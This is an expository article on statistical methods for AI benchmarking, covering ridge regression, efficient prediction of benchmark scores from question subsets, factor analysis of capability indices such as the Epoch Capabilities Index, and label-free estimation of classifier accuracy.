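The doubling point of 0.9 comes from one set of simulations and depends on how much unpredictable variation the target has. In the two-proxy example, a fall in the correlation from 0.99 to 0.49 raises the mean squared error from 0.005 to 0.255, about fiftyfold. If the target also had random variation with a variance of 0.25 that no proxy could predict, the same fall would only double the error, from 0.255 to 0.505.

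### What ridge regression cures

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, so the penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry of XᵀX. For any positive λ the inverse exists, even if some columns are exact copies of others. The weights shrink towards zero, which introduces a bias, but they also vary much less from sample to sample.

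Ridge regression, with λ equal to a tenth of the number of cases, makes the weights differ much less between the two samples. The sample that gave weights of 0.40 and 0.40 now gives 0.38 and 0.38, and the one that gave 1.40 and −0.60 now gives 0.47 and 0.29.

But the penalty also spreads weight across similar proxies, because the squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to 0.5, while the squares of 1 and 0 add up to 1. If the target equals proxy 1 and the labels are exact, ordinary least squares finds the correct weights of 1 and 0, but ridge regression with the same penalty gives 0.52 and 0.43. With those ridge weights, the error is 0.006 while the proxies correlate at 0.99, and rises to 0.41 once they are uncorrelated.

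Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out calibration cases. This does not protect against errors when the proxies diverge, because they agree in the held-out cases too. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so splitting a weight between two proxies incurs the same penalty as putting it all on one (½ + ½ = 1 + 0). It tends to set some weights to exactly zero, but when two proxies are nearly identical, noise in the labels may determine which one it keeps.

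Ridge regression therefore stabilizes the weights but doesn't show which proxy carries the information about the target. To find that out, the analyst needs calibration cases in which the proxies disagree, or some knowledge of why each proxy is related to the target.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

Running a language model on a large benchmark is expensive, particularly if each question requires long reasoning or code execution, so researchers try to predict the model's full score from its answers to a small subset of the questions. The target is the average score over all questions, and each answer in the subset is a proxy. The calibration sample consists of "source models" that have already answered every question. Anyone who pays for a full run can check the prediction.

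Collinearity is unavoidable when the regression has more questions than source models. A 10% subset of a 1,000-question benchmark gives 100 columns, but 30 source models give only 30 rows. At most 30 columns can be linearly independent, so XᵀX has no inverse and ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, address this in two steps. They first use a standard algorithm, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), to choose questions that are informative without repeating one another. The algorithm relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A question's relevance is its mutual information with the full score, and its redundancy is its average mutual information with the questions already chosen.

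The algorithm starts with the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. Suppose question A is already in the subset. Question B has a relevance of 0.38 but a redundancy with A of 0.60, because mostly the same models get both right, so its ratio is about 0.6. Question C has a relevance of 0.20 but a redundancy with A of 0.10, so its ratio is 2 and the algorithm picks C. Choosing by relevance alone gave worse predictions in the paper's tests.

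The second step predicts the full score with kernel ridge regression. Ordinary ridge regression gives each question one weight, so a correct answer to that question always adds the same amount to the prediction. But getting two questions right may be stronger or weaker evidence about a model than the two answers taken separately. The kernel version also uses the product of every pair of answers, which is 1 only if the model got both right. With 100 questions there are 4,950 such pairs, too many to estimate from 30 models without regularization.

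The method avoids handling the pairs one by one. It compares every two source models i and j through

K(i, j) = (xᵢ · xⱼ + 1)²

where xᵢ is the list of model i's answers, scored 1 or 0, and xᵢ · xⱼ counts the questions that both models got right. Expanding the square produces all the single answers and all the pairs. The regression then needs only one coefficient for each source model, which it finds from (K + λI)⁻¹y. Adding products of three or four answers made the predictions worse, probably through overfitting.

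### Gains on familiar models

Bowyer and colleagues ran their main tests on published results for 448 models on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and for about 80 models on six benchmarks from HELM, another public collection. They drew 15, 30 or 50 source models from across the range of scores and predicted the other models' scores from 5%, 10% or 15% of the questions.

With 30 source models and 10% of the questions, the new method had a root-mean-square error of about 1.9 percentage points on the leaderboard benchmarks. Averaging a model's answers to a random 10% of the questions gave an error of 3.5 points. The new method also ordered about 92% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 88% for random sampling.

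Much of the gain came from the regression. An older method, AnchorPoints, groups similar questions, picks one from each group, and weights it by the group's size. Its predictions improved greatly when the researchers kept its questions but replaced its weights with kernel ridge regression. Choosing the questions with mRMR helped further on benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, provided there were enough source models. With very few source models, mRMR could not reliably identify the informative questions. On document summaries, which receive continuous scores, mRMR did not consistently beat a brute-force search through random subsets.

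The leaderboard may also make prediction look easier than it is. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most of the leaderboard's models are adaptations of a small set of base models. A random split can therefore put closely related models on both sides, and 30 source models may amount to fewer than 30 independent cases.

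Bowyer and colleagues partly checked for this by holding out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama. Their method's error was 1.92 points, compared with 1.90 for an ordinary split of the same benchmarks. So a new developer's models need not be a problem if they are about as capable as the source models.

### Stronger models than any in the calibration sample

A new flagship model is usually meant to outperform its predecessors. To simulate this, Bowyer and colleagues ranked the leaderboard models by their true scores on each benchmark, took 30 source models from the weakest 50% or 70%, and tested only on the strongest 30% of models. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points, using 10% of the questions.

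| Method | Source models from the full range | From the weakest 70% | From the weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 |
| mRMR with ordinary ridge regression | 2.22 | 9.14 | 12.17 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with kernel ridge regression | 2.31 | 8.51 | 11.18 |
| AnchorPoints | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Average of random questions | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
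| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 |

When the source models come from the weaker half, the method that does best on familiar models has almost six times its former error. Random sampling's error barely changes, and it now beats every method except AIPW, which corrects the bias of its own regression. AIPW's lead is small, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of random sampling. The gp-IRT method, which combines representative questions with an item response model (a statistical model of ability and question difficulty), degrades much less than the other structured methods but still does worse than random sampling.

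Rankings also suffer when the source models come from the weaker half. mRMR with kernel ridge regression then puts about 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for random sampling. This is probably not because the strong models' scores are too close together to rank well, since random sampling misordered almost as many pairs, about 11.5%, when the test models came from the full range.

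The mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the root-mean-square error when errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the two are equal when every prediction is off by the same amount. For mRMR with kernel ridge regression, the ratio is 0.80 on familiar models and 0.93 when the source models come from the weaker half. For random sampling and AIPW, it stays close to 0.8. The rise to 0.93 suggests that the regression misses mostly in one direction. This fits the paper's observation that the method tends to underestimate models near the top of the range even in the ordinary tests.

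One likely reason is that the algorithm tends to select questions of medium difficulty, which separate the source models best. A much stronger model may get nearly all of them right. If two models answer every selected question correctly, they receive the same prediction, even if one would score 75% on the full benchmark and the other 90%.

Collinearity shift may also contribute. Among weak models, two questions may be interchangeable because the same few models get both right, while stronger models may reliably get only one of them right. But the experiment changes both the range of ability and the correlations between questions, and the researchers did not separate their effects. The experiment is evidence that the fitted relation fails for stronger models, but only weak evidence that collinearity shift is the cause.

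Random sampling avoids both problems because it uses no data from the source models. The average over randomly chosen questions is an unbiased estimate of the full score for any model, however strong, and its error depends mainly on the number of questions.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, keeps this advantage and still makes some use of the source models. According to Bowyer and colleagues, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed it for exactly this situation in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). It asks the new model a random set of questions, then fits a ridge regression that predicts whether the model gets a question right from how the source models did on that question. The regression's predictions serve only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

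estimate = average on asked questions + (share not asked) × (average prediction for unasked questions − average prediction for asked questions)

Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions chosen at random from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 68% on those 100 questions and 64% on the other 900. The sample looks 4 points easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 70 − 0.9 × 4, or 66.4%. If the regression were 10 points too low on every question, it would predict 58% and 54%, but the estimate would still be 66.4% because a constant bias cancels out.

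AIPW is less accurate on familiar models, with an error of 3.0 points compared with 1.9 for the best method. Bowyer and colleagues intend their method for familiar cases, such as tracking a model during training, and advise against using its question subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. For a new flagship model, a random sample is safer unless the source models include some of similar strength.

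### Fewer source models and unseen tasks

Few source models are available for new benchmarks. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) tested prediction with only ten. Its method, RepCore, groups similar questions using the source models' activations and selects one from each group. It then predicts the new model's answers to the remaining questions with a ridge regression on a single proxy, the share of source models that got each question right.

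Averaging the ten source models removes the collinearity between them by fixing equal weights in advance. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the ten columns separate, but the average recovered the ranking of models more reliably because there were too few selected questions to estimate ten separate weights well.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, RepCore's mean absolute error with 20 questions was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for random selection and 13.4 for AnchorPoints. With 50 questions, RepCore's error was 3.2 points and random selection's was 3.7. The advantage over random selection is modest. These tests also split the models at random, so they don't measure how well RepCore would do on models stronger than its sources.

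Overlap between benchmarks can also help predict a model's performance on tasks it has not attempted. Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. For each new model, they chose questions one at a time based on its earlier answers, and predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

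If the remaining error were only sampling noise, eight times as many questions should have cut it by almost two thirds. The improvement was much smaller, which suggests that a few questions are enough to estimate what the tasks have in common, and that most of the remaining error comes from what is specific to each task.

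## Reducing many test scores to a few dimensions

Overlap between benchmarks makes it hard to tell what each score contributes, but it helps an analyst estimate what the scores have in common, which is roughly what people mean by a model's general ability. General ability is a latent variable, so the analyst has no true values to use in a regression. The analyst has only a table of scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, and tries to describe each row with a few numbers.

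### Three ways to summarise the table

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. With every benchmark rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a component is

t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

where z₁ to z_K are a model's scores on K benchmarks. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. The first component has the weights that maximise the variance of t, and each later one does the same while staying uncorrelated with those before it. The variances of all the components add up to K, so a component with a variance of 4 on five benchmarks accounts for 80% of the total.

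PCA has no error term, so it doesn't separate ability from measurement error. Luck on a small benchmark or a batch of wrong answer keys adds to the variance in scores, as ability does, and the components reflect some of both. Analysts usually choose to keep the first few components and treat the rest as noise, but PCA itself doesn't make that distinction.

Factor analysis starts from a model of why the scores correlate. Each score is a weighted sum of a few common factors, plus a part specific to that benchmark. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, write the correlations that follow as

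R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

R contains the correlations between benchmarks, and Λ contains the loadings, the weights of each factor in each benchmark. Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the variance specific to each benchmark, so two benchmarks can correlate only through the common factors.

With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor explains a share of each benchmark's variance equal to its squared loading (81%, 64% and 49%), or 65% on average. In PCA on the same correlations, the first component explains 76% because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Factor analysis treats all of that specific variance as error, even when some of it reflects a real skill that only one benchmark tests.

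Item response models come from educational testing, where they give the probability that a person answers a question correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapt the idea to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

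The error here is the difference between a model's actual score and the curve. The curve levels off near 0% and 100%, as scores do, while a weighted sum does not. The curve can also be fitted when scores are missing from the table. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four cells in five were empty, but enough models had scores on several of the same benchmarks to link the rest.

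### Why factors are not unique

Suppose a factor analysis of two maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks finds a general factor and a second factor that contrasts maths with coding. An analyst can rotate these factors by 45 degrees and get a maths factor and a coding factor instead.

| Loadings | General | Maths versus coding | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maths benchmark | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
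| Each coding benchmark | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

Both versions imply a correlation of 0.74 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.24 between subjects. In the first version, the correlation across subjects is 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.50 × 0.50. In the second it is 0.85 × 0.14, twice. This holds for any rotation. Rotating the factors multiplies Λ by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and then

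(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

A general ability with a bias towards one subject fits the scores on the four benchmarks exactly as well as two separate skills do, so we cannot tell which of the two models have from any amount of data on those benchmarks.

PCA gives a unique answer only because it requires the first component to have the largest possible variance. If all the benchmarks correlate positively, the first component must give every benchmark a positive weight. A "general" first component therefore follows from the positive correlations and adds no evidence for a general ability.

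Maimon and colleagues applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 tasks and kept eight factors, which they named with the help of language models. The factors include everyday language understanding, reading long documents, and graduate-level reasoning, and none covers everything. They were stable, each moving by less than 14 degrees when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models. This shows that similar data would produce the same factors, but not that each named factor is a separate skill. Some of the names also have little evidence behind them. For example, the factor for social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38, so it accounts for at most about 14% of the variance in any task.

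An item response model with one dimension has a milder version of this problem. Its predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you divide them all by a constant and multiply the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice affects only the units, whereas a rotation changes what the numbers seem to measure.

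### Why the share of variance differs

Published estimates of how much of the variation in test scores one dimension explains range from about half to 90%, and the studies differ in their models and data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) had by far the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from a public comparison site. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) included only models with a score on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers the widest variety of tasks.

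| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | PCA | nearly 80% for the first component, about 97% for three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those from 2023 or later | PCA | about half |

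The 97% is the combined share of three components, so the comparable figure from Ruan and colleagues is nearly 80%. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. According to Ruan and colleagues, these account for 82%, which is also a combined share. The choice between PCA and factor analysis probably explains little of the remaining difference. It made a difference of 11 percentage points with three benchmarks, but for ten benchmarks with pairwise correlations of 0.75, factor analysis gives 75% and PCA gives 77.5%.

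The size of the first component depends heavily on the range of ability in the sample. Suppose two benchmarks both measure ability, with independent errors of variance 1. If ability has a variance of 9 among the models tested, the benchmarks correlate at 9/(9+1) = 0.9. If it has a variance of 1, they correlate at only 0.5. A sample that mixes old, weak models with new, strong ones will therefore show a larger first component than a sample of models with similar ability, even if the benchmarks and the skills they require are the same.

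Krakauer's 19 models run from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When he removed a straight-line trend over time from every benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. He compares the 90% with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests, but the people who take those tests are not separated by several years of engineering progress, as the models are. Giving one set of tests to everyone aged five to thirty would also produce a very large first component.

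Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, warns that the correlations between its benchmarks depend partly on when the tested models were released. The median rank correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Others cover only about a year of releases, which makes them more likely to disagree with the rest.

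The choice of benchmarks also affects the share. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, short programming problems and graduate science, all in writing. Epoch AI's analysis adds video questions, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. These tasks require abilities that a written exam does not, so one dimension should account for less of the variation.

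Missing scores are harder to account for. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in under 1% of their table. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is only 42% complete, and keeping only the models with all five core scores halves the sample. Epoch AI fills each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This does little harm if similar models perform alike. But a filled-in score can hide an unusual, untested strength or obscure a real correlation, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

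Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. Three components can always account for all the variance among four models, so the first would account for at least a third even if the scores were random, and a single unusual model can change that share substantially. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group is too small for a statistical test. The share would also fall somewhat because the newer models are closer together in ability and several score near the top on older benchmarks. When he analyses the older and newer models together, the first component still accounts for more than 90% of the variance.

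### Predicting results from a few dimensions

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the computation that went into training it. Researchers usually fit one to a single family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, because developers differ in how much performance they get from the same computation. That leaves them with three to five points on the curve. Ruan and colleagues instead use principal components as a measure of scale, which lets them combine families. Their observational scaling law has two parts:

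S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α

S is the list of a model's component scores, and C is its training computation. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently model family f turns computation into capability. E is the model's error rate on some harder task, and σ⁻¹ converts it to log-odds, ln(E/(1 − E)), to undo the S-shaped curve. The constants α and β are the same for every family. The analyst needs only the second equation to predict the error rate on the harder task, so the method also works for closed models whose training computation is secret.

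Within model families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation, with an R² above 0.9. Ruan and colleagues then fitted the second equation to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and report that it predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, where a model must take a series of actions. The benchmark regressions of Bowyer and colleagues did worse on models stronger than their calibration sample. The S-shaped curve may help because, unlike a straight line, it can level off. Using three components may also help because it leaves far fewer weights to estimate. GPT-4 is only one model, but Ruan and colleagues registered their fitted laws in advance so that later models could test them.

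The Epoch Capabilities Index is Ho and colleagues' item response model with different units. According to Epoch AI, the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs at least four benchmark results to get a value. Each benchmark has its own curve relating the index to the expected score, so the index can also be used to predict a model's scores on benchmarks it has not been run on. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves account for 81% of the variance on average, though these are mostly the scores used to fit the curves.

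The index can also predict a result on a quite different scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. Ho and colleagues took the models with both a capability estimate and a time horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them, and tested it on the others:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

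The line gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. It had an R² of 0.85 for the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 0.75 for a line based only on GPQA Diamond scores. A line based on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but it used only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

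An increase of 0.19 in capability, which was about 5 points on the published index when Epoch AI launched it, doubles the predicted horizon. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capability to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval assumes that both the trend and the line relating capability to horizon continue.

Nobody can currently check the time horizons that the index predicts for the strongest models. METR (2026) states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. A model with an index of 165 would have a predicted horizon of about 24 hours, three doublings above GPT-5's. The true horizon could be much lower if success at day-long tasks depends more on noticing and repairing one's own mistakes than success at exam questions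 does, and the calibration sample would not show this. Even a METR measurement that agreed with the prediction would not confirm it, because measurements at that level are unreliable. Until someone builds and times longer tasks, the time horizon, which was an observed target for weaker models, is in practice a latent variable for the strongest ones. A horizon computed for them from the index is an extrapolation and adds no information to the index.

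The index has a similar weakness when its own benchmarks become too easy. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 3, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to an increase in capability of 0.013. Going from 98% to 99% corresponds to an increase of 0.23, enough to more than double the predicted time horizon, although a few mislabelled questions could produce the same change in score. Ho and colleagues think their model probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest, very hard benchmarks, because nearly all scores so far are close to zero, where the curve is flat.

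### One ability, or everything improving at once

Epoch AI's analysis also found a second component, which was borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape. It gives positive weights to benchmarks for office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to those for video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their one-dimensional model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while several of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

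The larger dispute is about what causes the first component, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and have to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Psychologists have had this argument about people for over a century. Krakauer cites the statistician Godfrey Thomson, who pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, even if no general ability exists.

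Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and agent tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. But a single underlying ability combined with some specialised training would also produce a large first component and a small second one. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every improvement carried over to everything else. The specialised training might still improve other tasks, however.

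Krakauer removes the first component and looks for specialisation in what remains. Seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks are then negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. He concludes that the general factor had been masking trade-offs between skills. The arithmetic of PCA would produce most of this even without trade-offs. His first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative remainders on others. If five remainders add up to exactly zero and have equal variances, their average correlation is −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition maths and graduate science still correlate at +0.59, and school maths and programming at +0.53, which suggests two groups of skills, although 19 models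 is a small sample for such a conclusion.

One test Epoch AI proposes is to check whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual correlate with the general component. If the component reflects a deep underlying ability, they should, even if no developer has worked on that task. It is hard to know which tasks are unusual, because developers do not publish their training data.

The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to such a test. They adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten recent models: completing patterns of figures (Raven's matrices), finding hidden tokens while keeping track of earlier moves, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep view predicts. Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09.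 With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this is weak evidence that solving visual patterns is separate from the other abilities.

A developer could run a more direct, controlled experiment by training copies of one model, each on a single kind of task, and measuring the effect on scores for all the other kinds. If training on code alone also raised scores in mathematics, video and computer use, roughly in proportion to their weights in the first component, that would support the deep view. If it raised only coding scores, the contingent view would be right for that kind of training. Tables of finished models' scores can't provide this evidence, because each developer has changed many things at once.

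The answer affects what one can infer from a high index value. In a deep world, the index should predict performance on a new kind of task fairly well, whereas in a contingent world it would predict performance only on tasks like those developers have chosen to work on.

### Separating scale from capability

The general component may also reflect model size. In a school with pupils of all ages, vocabulary and running speed correlate because both increase with age, so a factor analysis would find a "general" factor that is mostly age. In a University of Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that something similar happens with language models. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns finds that ordinary factor models extract a dominant factor that seems to be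 a proxy for parameter count, and that the first component in an observational scaling law has the same problem.

His "structured capabilities model" puts size into the analysis explicitly. In outline, it has two layers:

capability = baseline + slope × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

The first layer comes from scaling laws and lets each capability grow with model size at its own rate. The second comes from factor analysis and, unlike PCA, allows for measurement error in each benchmark. If two capabilities correlate only because both grow with size, the first layer explains the correlation without a general factor. The remaining variation shows which models are better at something than their size would suggest.

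Kearns fitted his model, the factor model and the observational scaling law to Open LLM Leaderboard results on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. His model fit better than the factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the observational scaling law did. The second result is more persuasive because the other models had the same chance to succeed.

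The dominant factor may still be a general ability, even though accounting for size removes it. If larger models are better at every kind of reasoning, then size causes a general ability, and we would expect to find a factor that follows size. The statistical model separates the part of each capability that size predicts from the rest, but it does not show what size changes inside an AI model. The approach also needs parameter counts, which rules out most leading commercial models unless one uses estimates like Li's, which have errors of a factor of three or more. Two AI models of the same size can also differ widely in how much text they were trained on, and a statistical model that includes only size would count the effect of that difference as part of the remainder.

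### What an average cannot remove

All these methods produce a composite index, a single number computed from several indicators. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, distinguish two relations between an index and its target. In a reflective model, the target causes the indicators, as financial literacy causes correct answers to questions about interest rates. In a formative model, the indicators make up the target, as a household's possessions make up its wealth. Dropping one question from a financial literacy test makes the estimate a little less precise, but dropping houses from an index of wealth changes what it measures.

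The Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmarks as reflective, meaning that an underlying capability produces the scores. In a contingent world they would be closer to formative, and the choice of benchmarks would partly define "general capability". Either way, that choice affects the weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their results without changing any model's answers.

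Kearns expects many flawed benchmarks to give a better estimate than one, by the law of large numbers. This works for errors that are independent of one another. If k proxies each have an error variance of v and their errors correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging ten proxies with independent errors leaves 10% of the original error variance. If the errors correlate at 0.3, 37% remains (0.3 + 0.7/10). Averaging a hundred proxies would still leave 30.7%, and adding more could never reduce it below 30%.

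A single cause can distort a model's scores on many benchmarks. A developer may train on material that resembles many of them, or the model may handle the usual question format especially well. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others, which would raise these models' scores across benchmarks and make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

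Error left in an index also distorts conclusions about other variables. Millimet and Paloyo prove that no linear index can guarantee correct estimates of every coefficient in a multiple regression, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose success at some job depends only on a model's ability, and ability correlates at 0.5 with release date. Ability, release date and the error in each proxy all have a variance of 1. If an analyst regresses success on release date and an index of ability, the correct coefficient for release date is zero.

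| Index of ability | Error variance left | Reliability | Estimated effect of release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Ten proxies, independent errors | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Ten proxies, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited proxies, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

The analyst would wrongly conclude that newer models do better than older ones of equal ability, because the index misses part of the difference in ability.

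Agreement between proxies does not reveal errors they share, as with the cautious model that declined questions in both halves of a test. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability that Maimon and colleagues also use, relies on this agreement. In the example of ten proxies with correlated errors, each pair of proxies correlates at 0.65 and alpha is 0.95, although the true reliability is 0.73. Factor analysis has the same problem because it attributes everything the benchmarks share, including shared error, to the common factor.

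Adding proxies with different sources of error helps more than adding similar ones. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, so its index does not depend only on results developers choose to publish. This reduces the error from selective reporting, but not the error from training models to do well on benchmarks, which raises their scores no matter who runs the tests.

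## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Unlike general ability, a classifier's accuracy on new data has a true value that can be measured by labeling the data. Without labels, the usual proxy is the classifier's confidence.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the new data. This works if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its answers at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. But a classifier that is well calibrated on old data often isn't on new data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that average confidence can then overestimate a detector's accuracy.

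### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), that uses confidence only to sort cases. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled old cases that it did not see in training, and compute its error rate.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals that error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled new cases. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

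Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 old cases wrong. The analyst sorts all 1,000 by confidence and sets the threshold just above the 100th lowest score, say at 0.72. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.72, the estimated error rate is 25%.

The 100 old cases below the threshold need not be the 100 errors. Perhaps only 60 of them are wrong, and the other 40 errors lie above the threshold, where they offset the 40 right answers below it. The estimate is correct on the new data only if the number of right answers below the threshold again equals the number of errors above it. If 60% of the 250 new cases below the threshold are wrong, 100 are right, so there must be 100 errors among the 750 cases above it. That is an error rate of 13.3%, three times the old rate of 4.4% (40 out of 900).

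If the error rate above the threshold had stayed at 4.4%, the true error rate on the new data would be about 18%, and ATC would overestimate it. ATC's estimate is right in this example only if confident answers have become less reliable. Neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data, which probably helps explain why ATC often beats the simple average.

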